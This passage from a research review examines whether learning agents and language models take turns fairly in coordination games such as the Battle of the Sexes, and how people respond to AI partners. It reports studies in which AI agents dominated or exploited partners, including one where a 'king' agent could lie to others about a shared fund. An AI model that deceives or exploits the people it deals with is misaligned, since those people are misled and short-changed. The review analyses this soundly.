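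| 10 | 0.048 | 0.111 | −57% | −10% |

Agents without this memory did even worse in large groups, and groups of ten had an EALT 92 percent below chance. The paper also converts CALT into the number of agents that would produce the same score by alternating perfectly while the rest never won. On that scale, ten agents with memory were equivalent to 2.19 alternating agents.

Conventional fairness scores barely reflected the agents' poor turn-taking. With five agents, the lowest earner's total reward was 96 percent of the highest earner's, while CALT was 74 percent below chance. The paper's fairness ratios also leave out any agent whose count is zero. If one of two players won every time, the ratio of wins would therefore be 1, whereas Hawkins and Goldstone's version would be 0.

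CALT rose early in training, when the agents were still exploring heavily, and then fell below the random level as exploration declined. Random play spreads wins among the agents, but access to the prize became more concentrated as they came to rely on their Q-values. The paper attributes this partly to delayed rewards, since an agent that gives way gets nothing until its own turn comes, up to n episodes later. Each agent was also learning from partners whose behaviour kept changing.

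Some of the failure may come from how the experimenters set up the learners. Agents without memory saw only positions, and every episode began from the same ones. If their Q-values stopped changing and they stopped exploring, they would repeat the same episode forever, so they could not take turns by following a fixed policy. The paper states that both kinds of agent could represent a rotation, but this seems to be true only of those with memory. The failure of the agents with memory is more informative, because remembering the last winner is enough to rotate in a group of any size, with B following A, C following B, and so on.

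The pairs may also have had too little training to learn turn-taking. Their discount factor of 0.999 and learning rate of 0.3 were within the range that produced turn-taking in the earlier study of loss aversion, but turn-taking in that study required more than 100,000 rounds, and these pairs trained for only 1,000 episodes. Groups of ten trained for 385,281 episodes and still fell below chance, though their task was much harder. All the experiments used the same learning parameters, and the only more powerful learner tested was a deep Q-network, which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network. With three agents and no memory of the last winner, it had a CALT of 0.126, compared with 0.134 for the ordinary learner and 0.359 for random play.

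## Language models playing each other and scripted partners

A language model starts a repeated game with advantages over a Q-learner. It reads the rules in its prompt (the text it receives before answering), and its training text probably included descriptions of people taking turns. After each round, the experimenters add the result to the prompt and ask for the next choice. The model's parameters do not change during the game, so it can adapt only by using the results in its prompt.

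### GPT-4 against an alternating script

Akata and colleagues published their tests in 2025 but ran them on models from 2022 and 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero. They accepted only a one-token answer naming the chosen option, so the models could not reason in writing first.

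The models first played a wide range of ten-round, two-player games. GPT-4 did best, earning on average 85 percent of the most points it could have earned. It scored 99 percent in games where both players want the same outcome, 87 percent in the Prisoner's Dilemma family and 80 percent in the family that includes the Battle of the Sexes. In the Battle of the Sexes, a player who always gets its way scores 100 percent and one who alternates perfectly with its partner scores 85 percent, so a higher score can mean only that the player got its way more often.

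Akata and colleagues then had GPT-4 play the Battle of the Sexes with a scripted partner that switched options every round, starting with GPT-4's preferred option, football. GPT-4 chose football in all ten rounds, so the two coordinated only in the five rounds when the partner also chose football.

| | GPT-4's points | Script's points | Pair's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 always chooses football | 50 | 35 | 85 |
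| GPT-4 alternates with the script | 85 | 85 | 170 |

By holding out, GPT-4 reduced its own score by 35 points and its partner's by 50. Holding out can raise a player's score if the partner soon gives in, but this scripted partner never did.

The result did not depend on the wording of the prompt. GPT-4 still coordinated with the scripted partner in only half the rounds when Akata and colleagues renamed the options, changed their order or replaced points with dollars or coins. Describing the game as a cooking competition or a joint project did not improve coordination. When they changed the payoffs so that GPT-4 preferred the other option, it chose that one every time.

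GPT-4 could recognise its partner's alternating pattern. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the partner's next move, its predictions followed the pattern from round 5, or from round 3 when it was shown the same game as an outside observer. If GPT-4 had acted on its predictions from round 5 onwards, it would have earned 71 points instead of 50.

GPT-4 also conceded more often to a stubborn partner than to a fair one, at least when it was player 1. When a script chose the ballet every time, GPT-4 joined it in six of the ten rounds, so the script earned 60 points and GPT-4 earned 42. The alternating script earned only 35. This may be because the alternating script rewarded GPT-4 every second round for insisting on its own preference, whereas the stubborn script never did.

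This comparison is unreliable because each result seems to come from a single ten-round game. As player 2, who prefers the ballet, GPT-4 never chose football against a script that always did, but it chose football in six rounds against text-davinci-003, which also chose football every time.

### Predicting first and then choosing

Akata and colleagues next tried to connect GPT-4's predictions to its choices. Their method, social chain-of-thought, splits each round into two prompts.

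1. The first asks the model to predict the other player's next move.
2. The second reminds it of that prediction, asks it to imagine the outcome of each of its own options and then asks for its choice.

With this prompting, GPT-4 as player 1 began to alternate with the script in round 5 and matched its choice in eight of the ten rounds. GPT-4 scored 71 points and the script scored 65. The fairness ratio was 3/5, because GPT-4 chose football in each of the first four rounds. As player 2, GPT-4 matched the script in only three rounds, compared with five without the extra prompt. The benefit therefore depended on which side GPT-4 played, or perhaps on chance.

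Predicting a partner's move before choosing does not make an agent fair. In the Battle of the Sexes, the best reply to any predicted move is to go to the same place, so an agent that predicts correctly and then matches will follow whatever pattern its partner sets. Akata and colleagues' results for other partners show how unequal the outcomes can be.

| Partner of the prompted GPT-4 | Rounds in which they met | Prompted GPT-4's points | Partner's points |
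|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating script | 8 | 71 | 65 |
| GPT-4 without the extra prompt, as player 1 | 10 | 70 | 100 |
| A second prompted GPT-4, as player 2 | 10 | 100 | 70 |

In the last two rows, the pair earned the maximum of 170 points and had a fairness ratio of 0. The ordinary GPT-4 always chose football, and the prompted one gave way in every round. When the two swapped positions, the prompted GPT-4 still gave way in nine of ten rounds.

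The two prompted copies both chose football in every round. The method doesn't specify whose turn it is, so once both players act on the same expectation about where to meet, the outcome confirms it. They may have expected football at the start because it was the first option listed in the prompt.

A partner that knows an agent will always match its move can exploit the agent at no risk by insisting on its own preferred option every time. To protect itself, the agent would need another rule, such as refusing to follow a partner that has had the better outcome several times in a row. The agent would sometimes lose points by following that rule, so an agent that chooses the best reply to each predicted move will never adopt it.

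Social chain-of-thought also improved coordination when people played with GPT-4, though better coordination need not mean more sharing.

### Planning against a whole strategy

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, tested whether an agent does better when it looks more than one move ahead. The test used Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small model with downloadable weights. Two copies played the Battle of the Sexes, with the same payoffs of 10 and 7, for at least 200 rounds. From round 200 on, the game had a 75 percent chance of continuing after each round, so the players could not know which round would be the last.

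Kang compared direct answers and social chain-of-thought with a method called posterior-sampling best response. A posterior is a set of probabilities updated with evidence. The agent follows these steps in every round.

1. The language model reads the record of play and picks a description of the partner's strategy from a menu, such as "always football" or "alternate, starting with football". The prompt asks it to pick each description about as often as the evidence makes it likely.
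2. A separate program simulates each strategy that the agent could use against the one it picked, and adds up the agent's future points.
3. The agent makes the current move of whichever strategy earned the most.

The language model only guesses what the partner is doing, and the program chooses the move. Good results therefore show what the two can do together, and may be weak evidence of how the model would act alone.

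Suppose the agent prefers football and plans ten rounds ahead. The simulations would give it the following totals.

| The agent's strategy | If the partner alternates | If the partner always chooses the ballet |
|---|---|---|
| Always football | 50 | 0 |
| Always ballet | 35 | 70 |
| Alternate in step with the partner's schedule | 85 | 35 |

The agent would take turns with the first partner and give way to the second for all ten rounds. It would have made the same choices by matching one predicted move at a time. Looking ahead matters for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but Kang's own calculation confirms that an agent doesn't need it to keep taking turns in the Battle of the Sexes.

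An agent that looks ahead could resist a one-sided pattern if it expected its partner to back down. But the eight strategies Kang lists for this game are all fixed schedules, such as "football, football, ballet" repeated. None describes a partner who insists at first and yields after a few refusals. An agent choosing from that list would always conclude that resisting loses points for no gain.

Kang proved that agents using this method eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium if certain conditions hold. One is that each agent initially assigns some probability to its partner's actual strategy. The theorem does not determine which of the game's many equilibria they will reach.

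All three methods scored 100 percent in the Battle of the Sexes over rounds 190 to 200. Even copies that answered directly, with their reasoning switched off, had learned to coordinate. But the score counted any round in which both players chose the same event, so a pair that always went to football would have scored as well as one that took turns.

Kang also told the agents to expect a particular pattern and measured how often they followed it. Agents using posterior-sampling best response followed it in 100 percent of the late rounds, and agents using the two simpler methods never did. When the agents had to infer the payoffs from noisy rewards, the figures were 79 percent and zero. Agents using posterior-sampling best response can therefore keep to a pattern named in their instructions, but this does not show that they would choose a fair one, since Kang counts both taking turns and staying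 at one event as cooperative patterns for this game.

The zeros are also hard to interpret. A pair that always went to the same event would agree with a turn-taking schedule in about half of the rounds. To score zero on such a schedule, the copies must have failed to coordinate or alternated out of step with the schedule. If the instructions named a single event instead, the copies may have settled on the other one.

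### A single round between copies

Copies of a model might coordinate even without a history of play, by reasoning that they will think alike. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in one-round games without communication. The researchers told each player in the prompt that the other was running the same model. Each player then gave probabilities for its options, and the researchers used these to calculate the pair's expected total payoff.

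They placed that total on a scale from −1, the worst possible total, to 1, the best. A score of 0 means the pair did as well as in the worst equilibrium that treats both players alike, which for the Battle of the Sexes is the mixed equilibrium. With payoffs of 10 and 7, the pair gets about 8.2 points in the mixed equilibrium, 17 in the best outcome and 0 in a collision.

Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna beat the benchmark in nearly all of the two-player games. Gemini reached the best possible total in five of the seven game types. GPT-5.6 scored lower, between 0.47 and 0.60, in the Battle of the Sexes, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public-goods game. If the Battle of the Sexes payoffs were 10 and 7, scores in that range would mean that the copies met 73 to 79 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent in the mixed equilibrium.

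Some of the smaller models did far worse than the benchmark. Gemma 4 e4B, a small Google model, scored −0.88 in the Battle of the Sexes. If the payoffs were the same, that would mean meeting only about 6 percent of the time. Among the 11 small models (1 to 14 billion parameters), size was a poor predictor of performance. Sinishaw and colleagues caution that they ran the two large models on different systems and for a different number of trials, so they can't attribute the whole gap to ability.

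Identical reasoning can help or hurt two copies of a model, depending on how they frame the choice. If each copy decides whether to insist on its own favourite and both reach the same answer, they end up choosing different options. They can coordinate by deciding whose favourite to choose instead, provided both settle on player 1's, for example. In games where the players must choose different options, several small models scored below −0.5, and Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that the copies were duplicating each other's choices.

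The score uses only the total payoff, so it does not measure who benefits. Copies that always chose player 1's favourite would get a perfect score. That rule would be sensible in a single game, but if the copies used it in every round of a repeated game, it would become a dominance convention, as it did between the two prompted copies of GPT-4.

### When one agent has more to gain

Agents built on newer models sometimes hold back for each other's benefit. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), Yao, Chen and Zhang had copies of Google's Gemini Pro play a market game in which each agent decides how much to produce. An agent earns x(b − X), where x is its own production, X is total production and b is the value of a unit to that agent, so producing more reduces what the others earn.

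In one pair, b was 15 for both agents. Each started at 5 units, the selfish equilibrium, and earned 25 points a round. One agent cut its production, the other followed, and by the fifth round each was producing 3.75 units and earning 28.1 points. They raised production again near the end of the game.

The agents often mentioned fairness in their written reasoning, and Yao and colleagues conclude that fairness was central to their behaviour. They describe this behaviour with a formula that gives an agent credit for its partner's earnings and a penalty for producing a different amount from its partner. But they derived the formula from the same reasoning and choices it is meant to explain. In a second game, about bidding for a shared resource, the prompt included an explanation of how low bids would benefit everyone and advice to punish a partner who took advantage, so those agents did not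 have to discover cooperation for themselves.

When Yao and colleagues gave the two agents slightly different values of b, the agents still acted alike. With a large gap, they abruptly switched to selfish play. The payoff formula may explain this switch. The table compares selfish play with the best the pair could do if both produced the same amount.

| Values of b | Both produce the same amount | Both play selfishly |
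|---|---|---|
| 15 and 15 | 28.1 and 28.1 | 25 and 25 |
| 15 and 12 | 27.8 and 17.7 | 36 and 9 |

When the agents are equal, both earn more by holding back together, so a fair agent and a far-sighted selfish one would act the same way. When they are unequal, the stronger agent earns 8.2 points more a round if both play selfishly than if both hold back. The agents stopped treating each other equally when doing so would have lowered the stronger agent's score, so their earlier cooperation is weak evidence of a commitment to fairness.

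The unequal game also creates the same conflict between standards that Romero and Zhang studied in people. Equal production gives the agents unequal earnings, and the pair earns the most in total, about 56 points, if the weaker agent produces nothing.

In groups of more than two, the agents cooperated only if they could see what each of the others had done. The group's total production was enough to work out the payoffs, but agents who knew only that total behaved erratically. In Kuzmics and colleagues' experiments, groups of three people also shared better when they could see each other's choices.

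### When one agent has more power

Giving one agent more power can do more damage than giving it more to gain. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four copies of a model shared a fund that started at $120. The game lasted up to 12 rounds. In each round, every agent could withdraw up to $30, and the remaining money then doubled, to at most $120. The game ended early if less than $12 was left. An agent earned one point for every $3 it withdrew, plus a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the fund.

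If every agent withdraws $15, $60 is left and the fund returns to $120. Each agent earns 20 points a round, or 240 over the game.

Borah compared this equal arrangement with three unequal ones. In the first, a "boss" withdrew last, after seeing the others' choices, but had the same $30 limit. In the second, a "king" also withdrew last and could take everything that remained. The third also let the king lie to the others about the size of the fund. On average across 11 models, the share of games that lasted all 12 rounds was 34.5 percent lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7 percent lower with a king and 87.3 percent lower with a king who could lie.

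Survival differed a good deal between models. Groups of GPT-5 agents survived every game with a boss and none with a king. GPT-4o groups survived every game with an honest king and 60 percent of those with a king who could lie. Borah ran only five games for each model in each version, so these survival rates are rough.

Much of this behaviour was bad for the king too. After three others have withdrawn $15 each, a king who takes the remaining $75 in the first round earns 25 points and ends the game, giving up the chance to earn 240. A selfish king who planned ahead would wait until the last round to take everything. The kings in the surviving GPT-4o and o3 games did something close to this, taking little at first and a large share at the end.

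The models in failing groups could often answer questions about the rules correctly. GPT-4o-mini identified a sustainable withdrawal in all 50 test questions, yet its groups with a king collapsed within a round or two. GPT-4 had similarly predicted that its partner would alternate but had not acted on the prediction.

The same model also reasoned differently depending on its position. In a small hand-labelled sample from the version with lying, 88 percent of GPT-4o's explanations showed concern for the group when it was a subordinate, but only 50 percent when it was king. An agent with a consistent standard of fairness would apply it in both positions. The difference suggests that testing agents only as equals could make them look fairer than they are. However, Borah's game is about restraint rather than taking turns, so it cannot show how a powerful agent would behave in the Battle of the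 Sexes.

### Copies and unlike partners

Language models can form conventions fairly easily when they have no reason to prefer one over another. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, repeatedly paired agents at random within a group and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. The groups settled on a shared name without central direction. The agents all received the same reward whichever name they settled on, so this was a game of common interest and did not test whether they would share.

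Kang, Sinishaw and colleagues, Yao and colleagues, and Borah all paired agents with copies of themselves. Copies are likely to share habits, such as preferring the first option on a list, and these habits can produce agreement that would disappear with a different partner.

Two copies of the same model can behave differently if their instructions differ. In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) built software to test this and used it on the Prisoner's Dilemma and a ten-round Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 10 and 7. Both players in a game ran on the same model, either GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B or Mistral Large. The prompts told each player to be cooperative or selfish, without revealing the other's personality, and were written in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese or Chinese. They found that outcomes in these games depended on the model, the language and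 the assigned personality. A model's behaviour with one English prompt is therefore a poor basis for general claims about how it shares.

Akata and colleagues paired different models with each other. The table shows how often GPT-4, without social chain-of-thought, chose the same option as each partner in the Battle of the Sexes.

| GPT-4's partner | GPT-4 as player 1 (prefers football) | GPT-4 as player 2 (prefers ballet) |
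|---|---|---|
| Another GPT-4 | 60% | 60% |
| Llama 2 | 100% | 0% |
| text-davinci-002 | 100% | 10% |
| text-davinci-003 | 40% | 60% |
| Claude 2 | 50% | 20% |

Llama 2 chose football in every round, whichever side it played, and so did text-davinci-002. When GPT-4 preferred football, it and Llama 2 coordinated in every round and earned 100 and 70 points respectively, and Llama 2 seemed to be giving way generously. When they swapped sides, GPT-4 chose ballet in every round, so they never coordinated and both earned nothing.

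Llama 2 was probably choosing the first option in the prompt. Akata and colleagues had excluded several other models for doing that more than 95 percent of the time. Anyone who had seen only the first arrangement could have concluded that Llama 2 was an accommodating partner. To distinguish willingness to share from a fixed habit, experimenters need to test an agent on both sides of the game, shuffle the order of the options and include partners that are not copies of it.

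## People playing coordination games with AI partners

People change how they play in response to the agent, whereas a script follows the same rule whatever the agent does. People may hold out for a better deal, give up after a few rounds or stop trusting an agent that has let them down. A method that helps a language model coordinate with a script could therefore fail with people.

### Ten rounds with GPT-4

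Akata and colleagues recruited 195 people through the online research platform Prolific. Each person played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in random order. The researchers told participants that each partner would be either a person or an artificial agent, but every partner was GPT-4. In both games, one group played with ordinary GPT-4 and the other with a version that used social chain-of-thought, predicting its partner's move before choosing its own. After each game, participants guessed whether their partner had been a person.

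In the Battle of the Sexes, participants earned about 0.74 more points per round with the prompted version, and they and the AI chose the same event more often. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompt made mutual cooperation slightly more common but made no clear difference to participants' scores.

Participants were also more likely to think the prompted version was human. The size of this effect is uncertain because the paper's estimate of 0.54 falls outside its reported confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.42. The interval is probably a copying error, since the same one appears beside the result for mutual cooperation. People may have taken any partner that seemed responsive for a human, whether or not it shared fairly.

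The experiment had no pairs of people, so it can't show whether the prompted GPT-4 coordinated as well as a human partner would have. It was also short, at ten rounds. The prompted GPT-4 had needed four rounds to start alternating with a script, and many human pairs in earlier experiments needed far more than ten to settle on a pattern. Ten rounds also reveal little about whether a pattern would last.

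The stakes were also small. Each point was worth a penny, so a participant who gave way in every round would have earned 70 pence, compared with 85 for taking turns perfectly. Some people may have thought 15 pence was not worth a dispute.

### Who gave way?

More matches and higher scores for participants do not show that the two sides shared. Suppose a participant and the ordinary GPT-4 meet in six rounds out of ten, always at GPT-4's favourite event, so the participant earns 42 points and GPT-4 earns 60. If the prompt raises the number of meetings to eight, any of the following results is possible.

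| Where they meet | Participant's points | GPT-4's points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's favourite in all eight rounds | 56 | 80 |
| GPT-4's favourite six times, the participant's twice | 62 | 74 |
| Each side's favourite four times | 68 | 68 |
| The participant's favourite in all eight rounds | 80 | 56 |

The participant's score and the number of matches go up in every row. The participant always gave way in the first row, and GPT-4 always gave way in the last. The participant's points per match would distinguish these cases, since they would be 7 if the participant always gave way, 8.5 if the two gave way equally often and 10 if GPT-4 always gave way. In their main results, Akata and colleagues report scores and matches separately and do not break the matches down by whose favourite the pair chose.

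The sizes of the two effects suggest that GPT-4 did more of the yielding when prompted. The regression coefficient for matching was 0.33. If this is in log-odds, the usual unit for yes-or-no outcomes, the prompt added at most about 8 matches per 100 rounds. If all of those had been at GPT-4's favourite, they would have added less than 0.6 points a round to participants' scores. The estimated gain was 0.74, so participants would also have had to get their own favourite more often. This evidence is weak, though, because the confidence interval for the gain, 0.32 to 1.15, includes values below 0.6.

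GPT-4's behaviour with other partners also supports this, since the prompted version nearly always gave way to those who insisted on their own favourite option. If it did the same with people, participants who insisted from the start would have earned more than those who alternated, and averaging both groups together would hide the difference. Akata and colleagues have published every participant's choices, so anyone could check who gave way in each pair.

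It also matters whether GPT-4 responded to each participant during the game, because if it played a fixed sequence of moves, a participant's resistance could not have changed its moves. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) reused the human data and describes the partners as "pre-computed opponent strategies derived from GPT-4". Strategies prepared in advance could still have been responsive. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4 gives essentially the same answer whenever it receives the same history, and a participant choosing between two options can produce only 512 different histories before round 10, so 1,023 stored answers would cover a whole game. Akata and colleagues describe prompts that included the history of play, which fits responsive strategies better than fixed ones.

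### How S# chooses a strategy

*Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) was the main earlier attempt to build an algorithm that cooperates with people, and it didn't use a language model. The study first compared 25 existing algorithms across 144 types of two-player game. S++ performed best, with an average rank of 1.2 across six measures of success and three game lengths.

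An algorithm called Bully, which sticks to terms that favour itself, tied with S++ for the highest average payoff in games of 50,000 rounds. But it ranked 20th on a measure of how well each algorithm did with its worst partner.

Crandall and colleagues then added messages to S++ and called the result S#, pronounced "S sharp". S# follows six steps to choose among complete strategies, which they call experts.

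1. Before the game, S# uses the payoffs to work out several ways of sharing, including alternation between two outcomes. It leaves out longer cycles because a partner would find them hard to follow. It selects five arrangements, ranging from equal ones to ones that favour either side, and turns each into two experts. One expert just keeps to the arrangement. The other also punishes a partner who breaks it, until the partner has lost whatever it gained. With three further strategies, S# has 13 experts.
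2. It calculates the highest average payoff each expert could achieve and drops any expert that falls below its aspiration level, the payoff per round that it currently aims for.
3. If the partner has proposed a plan, S# keeps only the remaining experts that fit the plan. If none fit, it goes back to the full list from step 2.
4. It picks one expert from those left, and tends to stay with an expert that is meeting the aspiration level.
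5. It follows that expert for a block of m rounds.
6. It moves its aspiration level towards the average payoff it received in that block, and returns to step 2.

The formula for the last step is

new aspiration = λᵐ × old aspiration + (1 − λᵐ) × average payoff,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how slowly the level changes.

Suppose S# plays the Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 10 and 7, and λᵐ is set to 0.8. One of its experts insists on S#'s favourite outcome and could earn 10 a round, another alternates and could earn 8.5, and a third gives way and could earn 7. S# starts with an aspiration of 10, and its partner refuses to give way.

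| Blocks of rounds without a match | Aspiration level | Experts still available |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Insist |
| 1 | 8 | Insist, alternate |
| 2 | 6.4 | Insist, alternate, give way |

If S# tries alternation after the first failed block and the partner alternates too, S# earns 8.5 a round. Its aspiration then rises from 8 towards 8.5 but never exceeds it. The pattern is therefore stable, because alternation remains good enough and S# still does not consider giving way.

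If the partner gives in at once, S# earns 10 a round, its aspiration stays at 10, and it never adds alternation to the list. Even a message proposing to take turns would make no difference under these rules, because alternation would earn S# less than its aspiration. The partner therefore has to refuse to give in as well as propose taking turns.

In simulations of chicken, two copies of S++ each began with exploitative strategies and switched to fair ones when those failed. Against Bully, S++ learned to accept the worse outcome. Against a simpler learning algorithm, it kept playing for the better outcome until the other algorithm accepted the worse one.

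S# can arrive at a fair convention without preferring fairness, but only if its partner resists an unfair one. That could be a problem with people who dislike conflict, such as the more socially anxious participants in Lamba and colleagues' experiment, who were more willing to accept the smaller share. S# might end up taking turns with a confident person but dominating an anxious one.

### Short messages

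Each expert in S# has rules for sending messages from a fixed list of 19. An expert that punishes breaches starts by proposing its plan and adding a threat. If the partner keeps to the plan, S# sends praise. If the partner gains by breaking it, S# sends a complaint and announces a punishment. During the punishment, it sends messages expressing pleasure at the partner's losses, and afterwards it sends a message of forgiveness.

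Sending a message does not change the payoffs or bind the sender, so either side could lie. S# derives its proposals from the strategy it is about to follow, so it usually does what it announces. It gives less weight to proposals from a partner who does not carry them out, and it stops sending messages if the partner keeps ignoring S#'s proposals.

A message can settle in one round what would otherwise take many. In the example above, S# needed a block of failed rounds before it considered alternation. If its aspiration were already at 8 and the partner proposed taking turns, S# would discard the insisting expert immediately and alternate.

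### People playing with S++ and S#

S++ had already played with people without exchanging messages. In Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues' *Learning in Repeated Games* (2014), 58 people, mostly graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, played four games of 50 to 57 rounds each. They had a different partner in each game and did not know whether it was another person, S++ or an older learning algorithm. They earned between $5 and $15 depending on their payoffs, so they had more reason to care about the outcome than Akata and colleagues' participants did.

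S++ earned about as much with human partners as people did. That was a low standard, since pairs of people often failed to find a compromise that would have benefited both. In what appears to be the same study, Crandall and colleagues report that S++ and its human partners reached the cooperative solution in fewer than 30 percent of rounds.

One of the four games, Shapley's game, rewards taking turns. Each player has three options, and each combination of choices gives 1 point to one player or to neither. Players who choose at random average a third of a point per round, while players who take turns winning average half a point. But a pair in which one player wins every round also averages half a point per player, so the average payoffs that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues report do not show whether pairs shared the wins.

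Crandall and colleagues ran three studies, with 220 participants and 472 games. In the last one, 66 volunteers played with each other and with S# through an interface that hid who their partner was. They played chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Alternator Game, which players solve by taking turns. In some games, both sides could send messages at the start of each round, and people had to choose theirs from the same fixed list as S#.

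The main measure was how often a pair played the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains over what each could guarantee alone. This standard favours sharing. In the Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 10 and 7, for example, each player can guarantee an average of about 4.1 points a round. Alternation gives each player 4.4 points more, for a product of about 19, while dominance gives one player 5.9 more and the other 2.9 more, for a product of about 17.

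Without messages, two people did not cooperate often, and neither did a person and S#. Messages doubled the rate of cooperation for both kinds of pair. Two copies of S# cooperated about as often without messages as the other pairs did with messages. These figures combine all three games, and in chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, players can reach a fair result in a single round without taking turns. The figures are therefore better evidence that messages help people and machines cooperate in general than that messages help them take turns.

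People rated S# about as highly as human partners for intelligence, clarity of intentions and usefulness of messages. They were also about as likely to think S# was human as to think a human partner was. They judged it this way even though it sent more threats and hostile messages than people did, and less praise.

Crandall and colleagues attribute much of the difference between human pairs and pairs of S# to two human habits. Many people abandoned a cooperative pattern after establishing it, and nearly always earned less as a result. Quite a few also broke promises. S# rarely did either. Crandall and colleagues estimate that human pairs would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if everyone had been loyal and honest and nothing else about their play had changed.

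### Taking turns with blocks

The Block Game gives more direct evidence on taking turns. Two players share nine blocks and pick one at a time until each has three. A valid set earns the sum of the numbers on its blocks, and an invalid set loses points. The players can each build a set worth 18, or one can take all the squares for 40 points and leave the other with a set worth 10.

| Over two rounds | Player A | Player B |
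|---|---|---|
| Equal sets in both rounds | 36 | 36 |
| A takes the squares both times | 80 | 20 |
| They take turns with the squares | 50 | 50 |

A pair can be fair in every round, but each player then earns 36 points instead of the 50 they would earn by taking turns. As in Lv and colleagues' experiment, players can choose a safe compromise over taking turns. A player who always leaves the squares to their partner earns only 10 points a round, so they have a good reason to spoil the next set if the partner never reciprocates.

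Crandall and colleagues had people play this game with an early version of S#, which sent messages but didn't respond to those it received. It could not easily describe a whole sequence of picks, so it proposed plans in general terms, such as "Let's cooperate" or "I get the higher payoff", and its partner had to work out the details. Sending messages substantially raised S#'s payoffs with people, as it did for people playing each other.

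The result suggests that a vague proposal can be enough for turn-taking if both sides can see which plan it refers to. It is weaker evidence of equal sharing, because the average could also be 25 points a round if S# dominated half the pairs and people dominated the rest.

In *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020) used another resource-sharing game in which players had to balance efficiency, fairness and risk. When they could communicate, pairs of people and pairs of robots both typically learned an efficient but risky way to cooperate. Without communication, pairs of robots still often found the same solution. An algorithm's success with its own copies is therefore a poor guide to how much communication a person will need.

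### Hidden partners and adaptive agents

| Study | Partner | What participants knew about it | Rounds per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | GPT-4, with or without the extra prompt | It might be a person or an artificial agent | 10, known in advance |
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | A person, S++ or an older algorithm | Nothing | 50 to 57, not known in advance |
| Crandall and colleagues, last study | A person or S# | Nothing | Not known in advance |

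Hiding the partner's identity lets researchers compare how agents behave without people's opinions of machines affecting the result. But people who use an AI assistant usually know it is software, and they may be less willing to give way to it or less concerned about treating it fairly. Good results obtained with the partner's identity hidden may therefore not hold when people know they are playing with an AI.

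S++ and S# revised their strategies during the game, so a person could teach them that a one-sided pattern would not work, whereas GPT-4 relied only on the history in its prompt. S# also knew both sides' payoffs from the start, so it could work out the fair arrangements in advance. An assistant deciding whose meeting to move would first have to find out how much each party minded moving theirs.

### Current models

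It is unclear whether anyone has run this kind of experiment with a model more recent than GPT-4. For a paper published in March 2026, Shapira and colleagues took human choices in a repeated Battle of the Sexes from Akata and colleagues' study rather than collecting new ones. They also used records of people bargaining and negotiating with language models that appeared under names such as "Alice", but players in those games try to reach a deal rather than keep to a pattern over many rounds.

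Their analysis does bear on how well a language model could predict a human partner's choices. They compared 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model, trained only to predict text, and an aligned version, trained further to give answers that people approve of. They gave each model the rules and the history up to a certain round and measured the probability it assigned to each choice the person could make next.

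In Akata and colleagues' two games, the base model predicted people better in 81 of 94 comparisons, but in games played only once, the aligned model did better in 57 of 71. Shapira and colleagues argue that alignment training shifts a model's predictions towards how people ought to behave. Such predictions work well enough in a single round, but over many rounds people also retaliate and hold grudges.

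This could be a weakness for social chain-of-thought, which relies on predicting the partner's next move well. A model that expects people to be more reasonable than they are might keep waiting for a turn that its partner will not give it, or fail to see that its partner is punishing it for an earlier refusal. But the base models' advantage was smaller in these two games than in bargaining or negotiation, and the count combines the Battle of the Sexes with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Shapira and colleagues also read the predictions directly from the models' probabilities, without letting the models reason first. A current model that works through the history before answering may predict people better.

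## Whether people treat an AI as a party to a fair arrangement

An AI agent willing to take turns will still lose out if its partner never gives way. People often cooperate less with machines than with each other, a tendency researchers call the machine penalty. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that drivers deny autonomous vehicles the right of way at junctions more often than they deny it to other drivers. A junction is a small coordination game, since two cars cannot cross at once and each driver would rather go first.

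*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) measured the penalty among 2,905 people who played five games, one round each. ChatGPT could decide for one player, who still received the payoff. Most participants gave one answer in case their partner decided in person and another in case ChatGPT decided. The table shows four of the games.

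| What participants did | Person decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Trusted the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Offered the partner, out of 10 units | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Chose the most common option in a coordination game | 69% | 60% |

The game in the last row is the closest to a convention. Each player picked a planet from a list of five and earned 5 units if the two picks matched or 2 if they didn't. Nobody could gain at ChatGPT's expense by naming an unusual planet, so selfishness can't explain the difference. Participants were probably less sure what ChatGPT would pick, with good reason, since it rarely picked the most common planet. Part of the machine penalty may therefore come from the difficulty of predicting machines.

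The penalty disappeared when participants did not know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding. Dvorak and colleagues warn that the penalty may also weaken in repeated play, where people can correct mistaken expectations. Their study used a January 2023 version of ChatGPT, whose behavior most people had little experience predicting.

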